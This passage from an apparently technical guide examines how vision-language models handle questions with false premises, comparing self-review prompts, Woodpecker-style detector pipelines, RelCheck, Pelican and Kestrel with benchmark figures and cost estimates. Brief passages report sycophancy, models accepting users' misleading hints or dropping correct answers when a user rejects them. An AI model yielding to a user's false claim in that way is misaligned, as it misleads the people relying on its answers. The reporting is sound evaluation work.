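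Taking several drafts doesn't remove an error they all share either. If every draft answer is "Red", a majority vote will also return "Red". Voting did beat having the model pick its best answer for four of the six small models tested on geometry questions in *Aha Moment Revisited* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025).

### How often a review fixes or spoils an answer

A single accuracy figure does not separate the fix rate, which is the share of wrong drafts that the review corrects, from the spoil rate, which is the share of right drafts that it makes wrong.

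Multimodal models often keep their first answer. In *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) added "Wait" after answers from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking to make it reconsider. Only 0.3% of all answers went from wrong to right, and 0.2% went from right to wrong. With "Alternatively", none went from wrong to right, and 0.3% went from right to wrong.

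In *Sherlock*, Ding and Zhang (2025) put an error into the reasoning of two older models. On one benchmark, the models showed signs of reconsidering in only about a tenth of their continuations. Asking the models to correct complete answers didn't help, even when a second model supplied a critique.

Finding an error is also easier than fixing it. On multimodal exam questions, *mmJEE-Eval* (2025) reports that models detected errors in 52.9% of cases but corrected only 8% of those they detected. By contrast, *ESC* (2026) uses emotional cues to prompt the model to revise its answer and reports consistent gains on perception, reasoning and hallucination tests.

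Text-only studies show both rates more clearly. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models review their answers to several kinds of problem. The table converts some of their results, and the "Wait" result, into fix and spoil rates, shown as percentages.

| Model and task | Accuracy before | Fix rate | Spoil rate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
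| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, images, "Wait" | 79.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 79.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, logic formulas | 60.7 | 57.5 | 0.7 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, multiple-choice reasoning | 42.0 | 26.7 | 23.2 | 47.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0 | 19.6 | 37.9 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, multiple-choice reasoning | 84.0 | 25.0 | 3.5 | 85.1 |

Self-checks worked very well on the logic problems, which are hard to solve, but a model can check a proposed solution by substituting it into the formula. Checking whether an animal is a cat is no easier than identifying it in the first place, because the model has to recognise the animal again.

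### When the gain turns into a loss

The net effect of a self-check depends on the fix rate f, the spoil rate s and the accuracy of the drafts a:

Change in accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × s

The next table applies this to three invented pairs of rates. The changes are in percentage points.

| Accuracy of the drafts | Fix 20%, spoil 1% | Fix 20%, spoil 5% | Fix 40%, spoil 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +11.6 | +10.0 | +22.0 |
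| 60% | +7.4 | +5.0 | +13.0 |
| 80% | +3.2 | 0.0 | +4.0 |
| 95% | +0.1 | −3.8 | −2.8 |

A self-check helps less as draft answers become more accurate, because there are fewer wrong answers to fix and more correct ones to spoil. It breaks even when draft accuracy equals f / (f + s), where f is the share of wrong drafts it fixes and s is the share of correct drafts it spoils. If it fixes 20% and spoils 5%, the break-even accuracy is 80%, and above that the check does more harm than good. A stronger model won't necessarily offset this by fixing a larger share of its errors. In the text-only tests in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), weaker models fixed their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one.

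Most applications with few false premises start near the bottom of the table. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the model without a special prompt handled about 970 correctly and 30 wrongly. A self-check that fixed 40% of the wrong answers and spoiled 5% of the correct ones would fix about 12 and spoil about 49. To break even, it could spoil no more than about 1.2% of the correct answers.

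Repeating the check can lower accuracy. When Jin and colleagues ran five rounds of review and revision, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Using MirageCheck, a better reviewer, prevented the drop but left accuracy almost unchanged at 41.3%.

### A cautious self-check for the dog and the cat

None of these studies tests self-checks on matched questions with true and false premises about images, so a builder has to measure both rates. A reasonable version to start with combines the review and the revision in one call:

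> Here are an image, a question and a draft answer. Check whether the things the question mentions match the image, then check the draft. Reply "keep" unless something clearly visible contradicts the question or the draft. If something does, name it and write a corrected answer. Don't change the draft just because you can't confirm it.

If the draft is "Red", the review should name the dog and return "That's a dog, and its collar is red." The review can also remove a false correction, such as a claim that the animal isn't a dog when the user asks about the dog's collar.

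The combined call also avoids telling the model that it was wrong. In their revision prompt, Zhu and colleagues tell the model that a verifier disagrees and ask it to think again. This resembles a user rejecting an answer, which Pi and colleagues found can make models give up correct answers.

With the same invented token counts as before, the draft and review take about 2,230 input tokens, roughly twice as many as a plain question and slightly fewer than a premise check. The user also has to wait for the review, unless the application shows the draft first and risks having to retract it.

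A tester should save every draft along with its final answer, and calculate the fix and spoil rates separately for true and false premises. It's also worth testing the same instructions as a warning prompt, placed before the first answer. If the warning prompt catches as many false premises with no more false alarms, the extra call isn't needed.

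## Correcting the answer afterwards with a detector and a second model

A model that misreads a photo will often misread it again when it reviews its own answer. Post-hoc correction uses separate vision tools to check the answer and a language model to rewrite it. *Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known system of this kind. It needs no training. It uses only the image and the finished text, so it can correct a model that the builder accesses through an API.

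### Woodpecker's five stages

Woodpecker relies mainly on three ready-made models. GPT-3.5-turbo handles the text, BLIP-2 answers short questions about the image, and Grounding DINO finds objects. Grounding DINO is an open-set detector, which means it can look for things outside a fixed list of categories. It takes an image and a name such as "cat" and returns a box around each match with a confidence score.

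1. Concept extraction. GPT-3.5-turbo lists the main objects in the draft answer. The prompt asks for concrete objects that the draft presents as definitely there, grouped into general categories. If there are none, the model should return "None".
2. Question formulation. A template asks whether each object is in the image and how many there are. GPT-3.5-turbo then writes questions about attributes such as colour, action and position. Its prompt tells it to keep to things that are easy to see, and not to assume that the draft is true.
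3. Validation. Grounding DINO answers the questions about existence and number, and BLIP-2 answers the rest. Yin and colleagues chose BLIP-2 because it gave shorter answers than the multimodal models of the time, with fewer invented details.
4. Visual claims. The program turns the detector's results into statements such as "There is no cat." A small language model merges each attribute question with its answer, for example into "The collar is red."
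5. Rewriting. GPT-3.5-turbo receives the draft and the statements. The prompt tells it to change as little as possible, leave correct text alone, make the numbers match the detector's, and put the coordinates of each object's box after its name.

The coordinates let a person check a correction against the image. GPT-3.5-turbo never sees the image itself, so it depends entirely on the statements.

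### The dog and the cat in Woodpecker

Yin and colleagues didn't test questions like "What colour is the cat's collar?", so we have to infer the likely outcome from the design.

Suppose the draft is "The cat's collar is red." The first stage should return "cat" and "collar". If Grounding DINO works correctly, it finds a collar but no cat. The rewriter might then produce "There is no cat in the image, but there is a red collar", which catches the false claim about the cat. Or, like LogicCheckGPT, it might leave only "The collar is red." The instruction to change as little as possible probably makes the shorter version more likely.

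Neither reply names the dog. The pipeline checks only the objects in the draft, so it has no step for identifying the animal. It could still find the dog by chance, for instance if BLIP-2 answers "Where is the collar?" with "on a dog".

The pipeline can also leave the mistake uncorrected. If GPT-3.5-turbo applies the instruction about general categories too broadly and lists "animal" instead of "cat", the detector will find an animal even though there is no cat. If GPT-3.5-turbo asks BLIP-2 "What colour is the cat's collar?", it passes the user's false premise on to another model. BLIP-2 may answer "red", and the rewriter then receives one statement that there is no cat and another that the cat's collar is red.

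If the draft answer is only "Red", the first stage has nothing to extract, so the user receives "Red" unchecked. Yin and colleagues had the same problem with models that answered yes/no questions in one word. They combined each question and answer into a full statement, such as "Yes, there is a dog in the image", and also gave the question to the rewriter. The same step would turn "Red" into "The cat's collar is red", which the pipeline can check. *Pelican* (Sahu, Sikka and Divakaran, 2024) uses a language model to merge every question and answer into one claim before any checking begins.

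False alarms can arise in a similar way. If the user's question correctly assumes that the dog has a collar, but the detector misses the collar under the fur, the statement "There is no collar" may lead the rewriter to replace a correct answer with a false one.

### Results on existence questions

POPE, short for Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, asks "Is there a … in the image?" about objects that are present and objects that are absent, in equal numbers. Its three settings differ in how they choose the absent objects:

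- random: any object that isn't in the image
- popular: objects that are common across the whole image collection
- adversarial: objects that often appear alongside the ones in the image

The full benchmark has 27,000 questions on three image collections, according to *Mask What Matters* (2026). Yin and colleagues tested four open models from 2023 on 300 questions per setting, with six questions for each of 50 images. The error counts in the table, each out of 150, are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

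| Model and setting | Accuracy (%) | Absent objects accepted | Present objects denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, random | 54.67 → 85.33 | 38 → 10 | 98 → 34 |
| mPLUG-Owl, random | 62.00 → 86.33 | 106 → 8 | 8 → 33 |
| Otter, random | 72.33 → 86.67 | 70 → 8 | 13 → 32 |
| LLaVA, random | 86.00 → 87.67 | 18 → 5 | 24 → 32 |
| MiniGPT-4, adversarial | 55.00 → 82.33 | 47 → 23 | 88 → 30 |
| mPLUG-Owl, adversarial | 56.33 → 81.00 | 126 → 26 | 5 → 31 |
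| Otter, adversarial | 66.67 → 83.00 | 87 → 20 | 13 → 31 |
| LLaVA, adversarial | 73.33 → 80.67 | 57 → 24 | 23 → 34 |

Before correction, the models denied between 5 and 98 of the objects that were present. After correction, they all denied between 30 and 34. The corrected answers therefore seem to depend much more on the detector than on the original model, and the detector apparently misses about one object in five.

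MiniGPT-4, which had denied most of the objects present, improved on both counts. For LLaVA in the random setting, precision rose from 87.50% to 95.93% but recall fell from 84.00% to 78.67%. If users made 1,000 claims about objects, 50 of them false, then at the same rates the corrected model would catch about four more false claims but deny about 51 more true ones.

POPE's labels come from the annotations of COCO, a large collection of everyday photos, and they contain mistakes too, so some of the "present" objects may not be there. *RePOPE* (2025) re-annotates the images, finds that the mistakes are unevenly spread across POPE's settings, and reports that the corrected labels change the ranking of models. When a system is highly accurate, label mistakes can account for most of its apparent errors. In *SpecLook* (2026), a study of models that zoom in on images, the system made 234 apparent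 errors after a single look at the image. Of those answers, 137 were right under the corrected labels, and another 41 were to questions that RePOPE had removed as ambiguous.

### Results on counts, positions and colours

Yin and colleagues also used four parts of MME, a broader benchmark. Each part has 30 images with two yes/no questions per image, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". The score is:

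Score = 100 × (share of questions right + share of images with both questions right)

The maximum score is 200, and a model that always answers "yes" gets 50. The table shows scores before and after correction, rounded to whole numbers.

| Model | Existence | Count | Position | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 195 → 195 | 95 → 160 | 53 → 55 | 78 → 155 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 100 → 183 | 62 → 163 | 53 → 60 | 65 → 122 |
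| mPLUG-Owl | 102 → 200 | 73 → 132 | 58 → 78 | 67 → 145 |
| Otter | 185 → 195 | 95 → 160 | 50 → 52 | 118 → 165 |

Performance on counts and colours improved greatly, but performance on position barely changed for three of the four models. Yin and colleagues suggest that BLIP-2 reasons poorly about position, and that GPT-3.5-turbo can't work out positions from the bounding-box coordinates. This is a serious weakness for catching false premises, because location errors are the type that models catch least often without a warning.

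To measure the tools on their own, Yin and colleagues replaced the multimodal model with a stand-in that always answered "yes". Half of its answers were right before correction, and 79.2% were right afterwards. The remaining errors were wrong answers that the pipeline left alone and right answers that it changed to wrong ones. Grounding DINO produced most of the gains on existence and count, and BLIP-2 produced those on colour.

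In a smaller test with ten requests for image descriptions, GPT-4V rated the corrected descriptions 0.3 to 1.5 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale. The corrected versions also contained coordinates, which may have made them look more careful.

### The missing test on false premises

The questions in POPE and these parts of MME ask about a claim directly instead of presupposing it. Wang and colleagues built the presupposing questions in PVFH-Bench from templates such as "Is the {false object} above or below the {true object}?" A similar set would be a good test of whether Woodpecker extracts the absent object when the draft answer is only "above".

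The closest published result seems to be on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open-ended questions in eight categories introduced in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023). One category asks about things that aren't in the image. In *Volcano* (2023), Lee, Park and colleagues ran Woodpecker on the whole set. Woodpecker's replies scored 1.98 on a scale from 0 to 5, and 54% contained a hallucination. LLaVA-1.5-7B without correction scored 2.42, with hallucinations in 55% of replies.

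This comparison doesn't show that Woodpecker made the replies worse, because Lee and colleagues don't say which model wrote the drafts it corrected. They also give no separate score for Woodpecker on the questions about absent things. Sahu and colleagues report that Pelican lowered the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench by about 8% to 32%, depending on the model, but these figures also combine all the categories.

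A detector never receives the user's sentence, so there is good reason to expect outside tools to help with a user's false claims. *Sycophancy in Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) added misleading hints to POPE, such as "Is there a dog in the image? It seems like there isn't." In the random setting, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 52.3% for Qwen-VL and from 90.5% to 80.2% for LLaVA-NeXT. Volcano-style self-feedback, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer, lowered accuracy further for four of the five models. A detector given only the word "dog" would return the same result with or without the hint. The comparison didn't include a detector, however, and the hint could still affect the draft and the rewriting.

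### Better evidence about positions

*RelCheck* (Patil, Saxena and Andreopoulos, 2026) rebuilt Woodpecker with GPT-5.4-mini as the rewriter and a recent multimodal model in place of BLIP-2, but kept Grounding DINO as the detector. This version was used to correct LLaVA v1 13B's answers to 500 POPE questions per setting. In the adversarial setting, accuracy rose from 62.2% to 80.4%. In all three settings, recall fell from 98.2% to 79.2%. The pipeline again answered "no" for about a fifth of the objects that were present, because the newer language models did not make up for what the detector missed.

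Their own system, RelCheck, gives the rewriter two further kinds of evidence. One comes from simple geometry. The program compares the centres of two objects' boxes, with coordinates from 0 to 1, and applies rules such as:

A is left of B if x_A < x_B − 0.08

The rule gives no verdict when two objects are aligned to within a margin of 0.08. In one example, LLaVA incorrectly confirmed that a car was to the left of a fire hydrant. The rebuilt Woodpecker left the answer unchanged, but RelCheck used the boxes to determine that the car was on the right and corrected the answer. The rule can't judge whether one object is in front of or behind another, because the boxes don't record depth.

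The other evidence comes from RelTR, a model that takes only an image as input and lists relations such as "cat wearing hat". For the photo of the dog, it could therefore return "dog wearing collar" even though neither the user nor the draft mentions a dog. Unlike Woodpecker, RelCheck thus has a way to name the right animal, although Patil and colleagues didn't test RelCheck on false premises.

On MME's position questions, LLaVA scored 50.0 alone, 103.3 with the rebuilt Woodpecker and 135.0 with RelCheck. RelCheck's lead over Woodpecker there comes from only five more right answers out of 60. Across all four parts of MME, the two methods disagreed on 35 of 240 questions. RelCheck was right on 21 and Woodpecker on 14, a split that could easily be due to chance.

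A further comparison gives stronger support for the extra evidence, because a better rewriter did little without it. RelCheck's stronger rewriter, GPT-5.4, scored 580 in total when given Woodpecker's original kind of evidence, compared with 585 for the rebuilt Woodpecker and 630 for the full RelCheck. Patil and colleagues found the difference between 580 and 630 statistically significant (p = 0.025).

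RelCheck discards any correction that changes fewer than three characters or more than 50, to prevent trivial edits and wholesale rewrites. The three-character minimum is worth changing before anyone copies this rule, because it allows "cat" to be corrected to "dog" (three edits) but not "2 dogs" to "3 dogs" (one edit).

### Detectors that see what the user named

Sahu and colleagues found that open-set detectors sometimes report objects that aren't there, and this is a particular problem when the user's premise is false. If the program searches for a cat with Grounding DINO, the detector may draw a box around a dog, and the tool then confirms the user's mistake. The risk is probably greatest for look-alikes, such as a newspaper that the user calls a magazine.

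Pelican combines Grounding DINO with YOLO, which detects only a fixed list of categories but is more dependable on them. It also uses a question-answering model to confirm what Grounding DINO finds. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) describes a stricter version, used to prepare training data. YOLO and Grounding DINO check each object first, and any unclear case goes to two Qwen3-VL models, whose verdict counts only if they agree. A builder could apply the same rule to live answers, but it would require more model calls.

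Pelican can also check a claim about one of two dogs in a photo. It splits the claim into small steps and stores each object under its own name, such as "dog_right", so that later steps check the colour of the same dog. A language model writes short Python programs that carry out the steps, for example by cropping the image to one object and then querying its colour.

The rewriting rules also limit what the user can learn. In *HaloProbe* (2026), a separate method marks suspect objects without a detector, and a language model removes them from the text but is instructed not to introduce any new object. Given "The cat's collar is red", it could at best return "The collar is red." This rule prevents new mistakes in a long caption, but it also prevents the model from naming the correct object, which is the correction the user needs.

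### Segmentation and zooming with newer models

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Kestrel*, tested post-hoc correction on much stronger models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. Their system, Kestrel, works as follows:

1. The multimodal model drafts an answer and turns the question into claims that the image can confirm or refute.
2. SAM3, a tool that outlines every instance of a named thing, looks for the objects in each claim. The program saves the outlines, boxes and enlarged crops, and turns them into written notes.
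3. The multimodal model judges each claim as supported, contradicted or undecided, and has to cite the notes.
4. The program allows a change of answer only if the verdict is confident enough and cites evidence. Otherwise it keeps the answer and gathers more evidence, for up to three rounds.

The claims come from the question, so Kestrel would still have something to check if the draft answer were "Red", provided that the model lists "There is a cat" among the claims.

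Mao and colleagues also tested Woodpecker using Qwen3-VL for everything except the visual checks, and a version of Qwen3-VL that could zoom in on parts of the image. The table gives each system's POPE accuracy, averaged over three image collections and three settings, and its total MME score out of 800.

| Set-up | Qwen3-VL, POPE (%) | Qwen3-VL, MME | InternVL3.5, POPE (%) | InternVL3.5, MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
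| No correction | 86.5 | 731.7 | 86.9 | 743.3 |
| Zoom tool | 85.9 | 743.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Woodpecker | 87.9 | 731.7 | 88.4 | 715.0 |
| Kestrel | 89.8 | 760.0 | 89.9 | 763.3 |

Woodpecker had raised MiniGPT-4's accuracy by about 30 points, but it raised these models' POPE scores by less than two. On MME, it left Qwen3-VL's total unchanged and lowered InternVL3.5's by 28 points, with losses on count, position and colour.

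The zoom tool raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy from 89.0% to 91.0% in the random setting with COCO photos, but lowered it from 81.9% to 78.0% in the adversarial setting with another collection. Zooming gives the model a closer view, but the same model still selects the region and interprets it.

Kestrel's gain came from combining the outside tools with the claim checking. On COCO photos, Qwen3-VL scored 87.37% alone, 87.50% with only the tools, 87.58% with only the checking, and 89.45% with both. Mao and colleagues report only accuracy on POPE, without separate rates for absent and present objects. A chart of the changed answers shows that most of the initially correct answers stayed correct.

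### When the tool is weaker than the model

On a yes/no question, a tool and a model that disagree can't both be right. Suppose they disagree on a share D of the questions, and the tool is right in a share q of those cases. If the program always follows the tool, then:

Change in accuracy = D × q − D × (1 − q) = D × (2q − 1)

If the model and the tool disagree on 10% of questions, the effect of using the tool's answer depends on how often it is right in those cases. Accuracy rises by two points if the tool is right in 60% of them and falls by two points if it is right in 40%. The tool's overall accuracy isn't enough to show whether it will help, because the correction only changes answers where the two disagree.

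Models from 2023 often reported objects that weren't in the image, so when a detector's result disagreed with their output, the detector was usually right. Stronger models make fewer of these mistakes, which leaves less to correct. InternVL3.5 already had a perfect score on MME's existence questions, so adding a detector could only leave that score unchanged or lower it.

The share q also depends on how many of the users' claims are true. If nearly all are true, a detector that misses a fifth of the objects present will be wrong in most of its contradictions. A builder can estimate q by having a person check the images for a few hundred of the application's own questions on which the tool and the model disagree.

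Where the tool is weaker, the builder can treat its result as a reason to check again instead of as the final answer. Kestrel does something like this for existence claims. SAM3 normally reports an object only if its confidence is at least 0.5, but the program can repeat the search with a threshold of 0.35 before concluding that the object is absent.

A detector can't catch some false premises. Grounding DINO can find a shop's sign but can't read the word "Open" on it, and it can't judge whether a dog is sad. Checking such claims requires a text reader or another multimodal model.

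### Cost and delay

For each answer, Woodpecker makes three calls to GPT-3.5-turbo, runs the detector, and asks BLIP-2 each attribute question. Most of these steps need the result of the previous one, so they can't run at the same time. According to *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026), such methods need three to five sequential model calls, or outside models and detectors, for every sample.

Mao and colleagues measured the delay on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Qwen3-VL took 0.78 seconds per question alone and 18.75 seconds with Kestrel, about 24 times as long. Peak memory rose only from about 17 to 21 gigabytes. The first round took 12 seconds and raised accuracy from 87.37% to 89.28%, and the later rounds added less than 0.2 points, so a single round is a sensible starting point for a builder who can accept some of this delay.

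RelTR takes about 0.3 seconds per image, so the vision tools aren't necessarily the slow part. It needs no text, so the program can run it as soon as the user uploads the photo. The program can run Grounding DINO and SAM3 only once it has text describing what to look for.

Another way to save time is to run the tools only on doubtful answers. On POPE with the corrected labels, 98.0% of the answers that *SpecLook* accepted after a single look were correct, which suggests a program can recognise many easy questions. Those questions only asked whether an object was present, though. A model that answers "Red" may be quite sure of the colour and still have overlooked the cat.

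### Omni-Woodpecker

*Omni-Woodpecker* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, October 2026) has a similar name but works differently. It deals with models that take video and sound together. In the paper's example, a video shows a silent dog, and the model says the dog is barking because it sees a dog. Omni-Woodpecker compares the model's answer to the full input with its answer to the sound or the video alone. If they conflict, it changes the numbers inside the model as the model processes the input, to strengthen the evidence the question calls for.

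This method uses no detector and doesn't rewrite a finished answer. It raised Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's scores on two tests of audio-visual hallucination by 12.9 and 8.6 points. Using it requires access to the model's internal states, which an ordinary API doesn't provide. Chaoyou Fu worked on both systems, but results for one aren't evidence of how well the other works.

### Adapting the pipeline to false premises

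Several parts of these systems would fit together in a pipeline for the dog and the cat:

1. A language model merges the question and the draft "Red" into "The cat's collar is red."
2. A detector looks for a cat and a collar. It finds the collar but no convincing cat.
3. The program crops the photo to the area around the collar and asks a multimodal model "What animal is this?", without the user's question. The model answers "A dog."
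4. The detector looks for a dog, and finds one in the same place.
5. A language model rewrites the answer.

The third step provides the name that Woodpecker lacks, and the fourth makes a correction depend on two models instead of one. If the detector misses a cat that is in the image, the model should answer "A cat", and the program then keeps the draft.

The last call also needs different instructions from Woodpecker's, which ask for the smallest possible change and leave out what the user should hear about the mistake. They could read:

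> Here are a question, a draft answer and notes from tools that examined the image. Keep the draft unless a note marked "confirmed" contradicts the question or the draft. If one does, say briefly what the image shows instead, then answer based on that. A note marked "not found" doesn't prove that something is missing from the image.

With the note "Confirmed: the animal is a dog", the reply should be "That's a dog, and its collar is red." If the only note is "Not found: collar", a correct answer about the dog's collar should stay in the reply.

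This combination is untested. A builder should compare it with the plain model and with a version in which the multimodal model answers the detector's questions itself, in a separate call. If that version catches as many false premises and raises no more false alarms, the builder can do without the detector.
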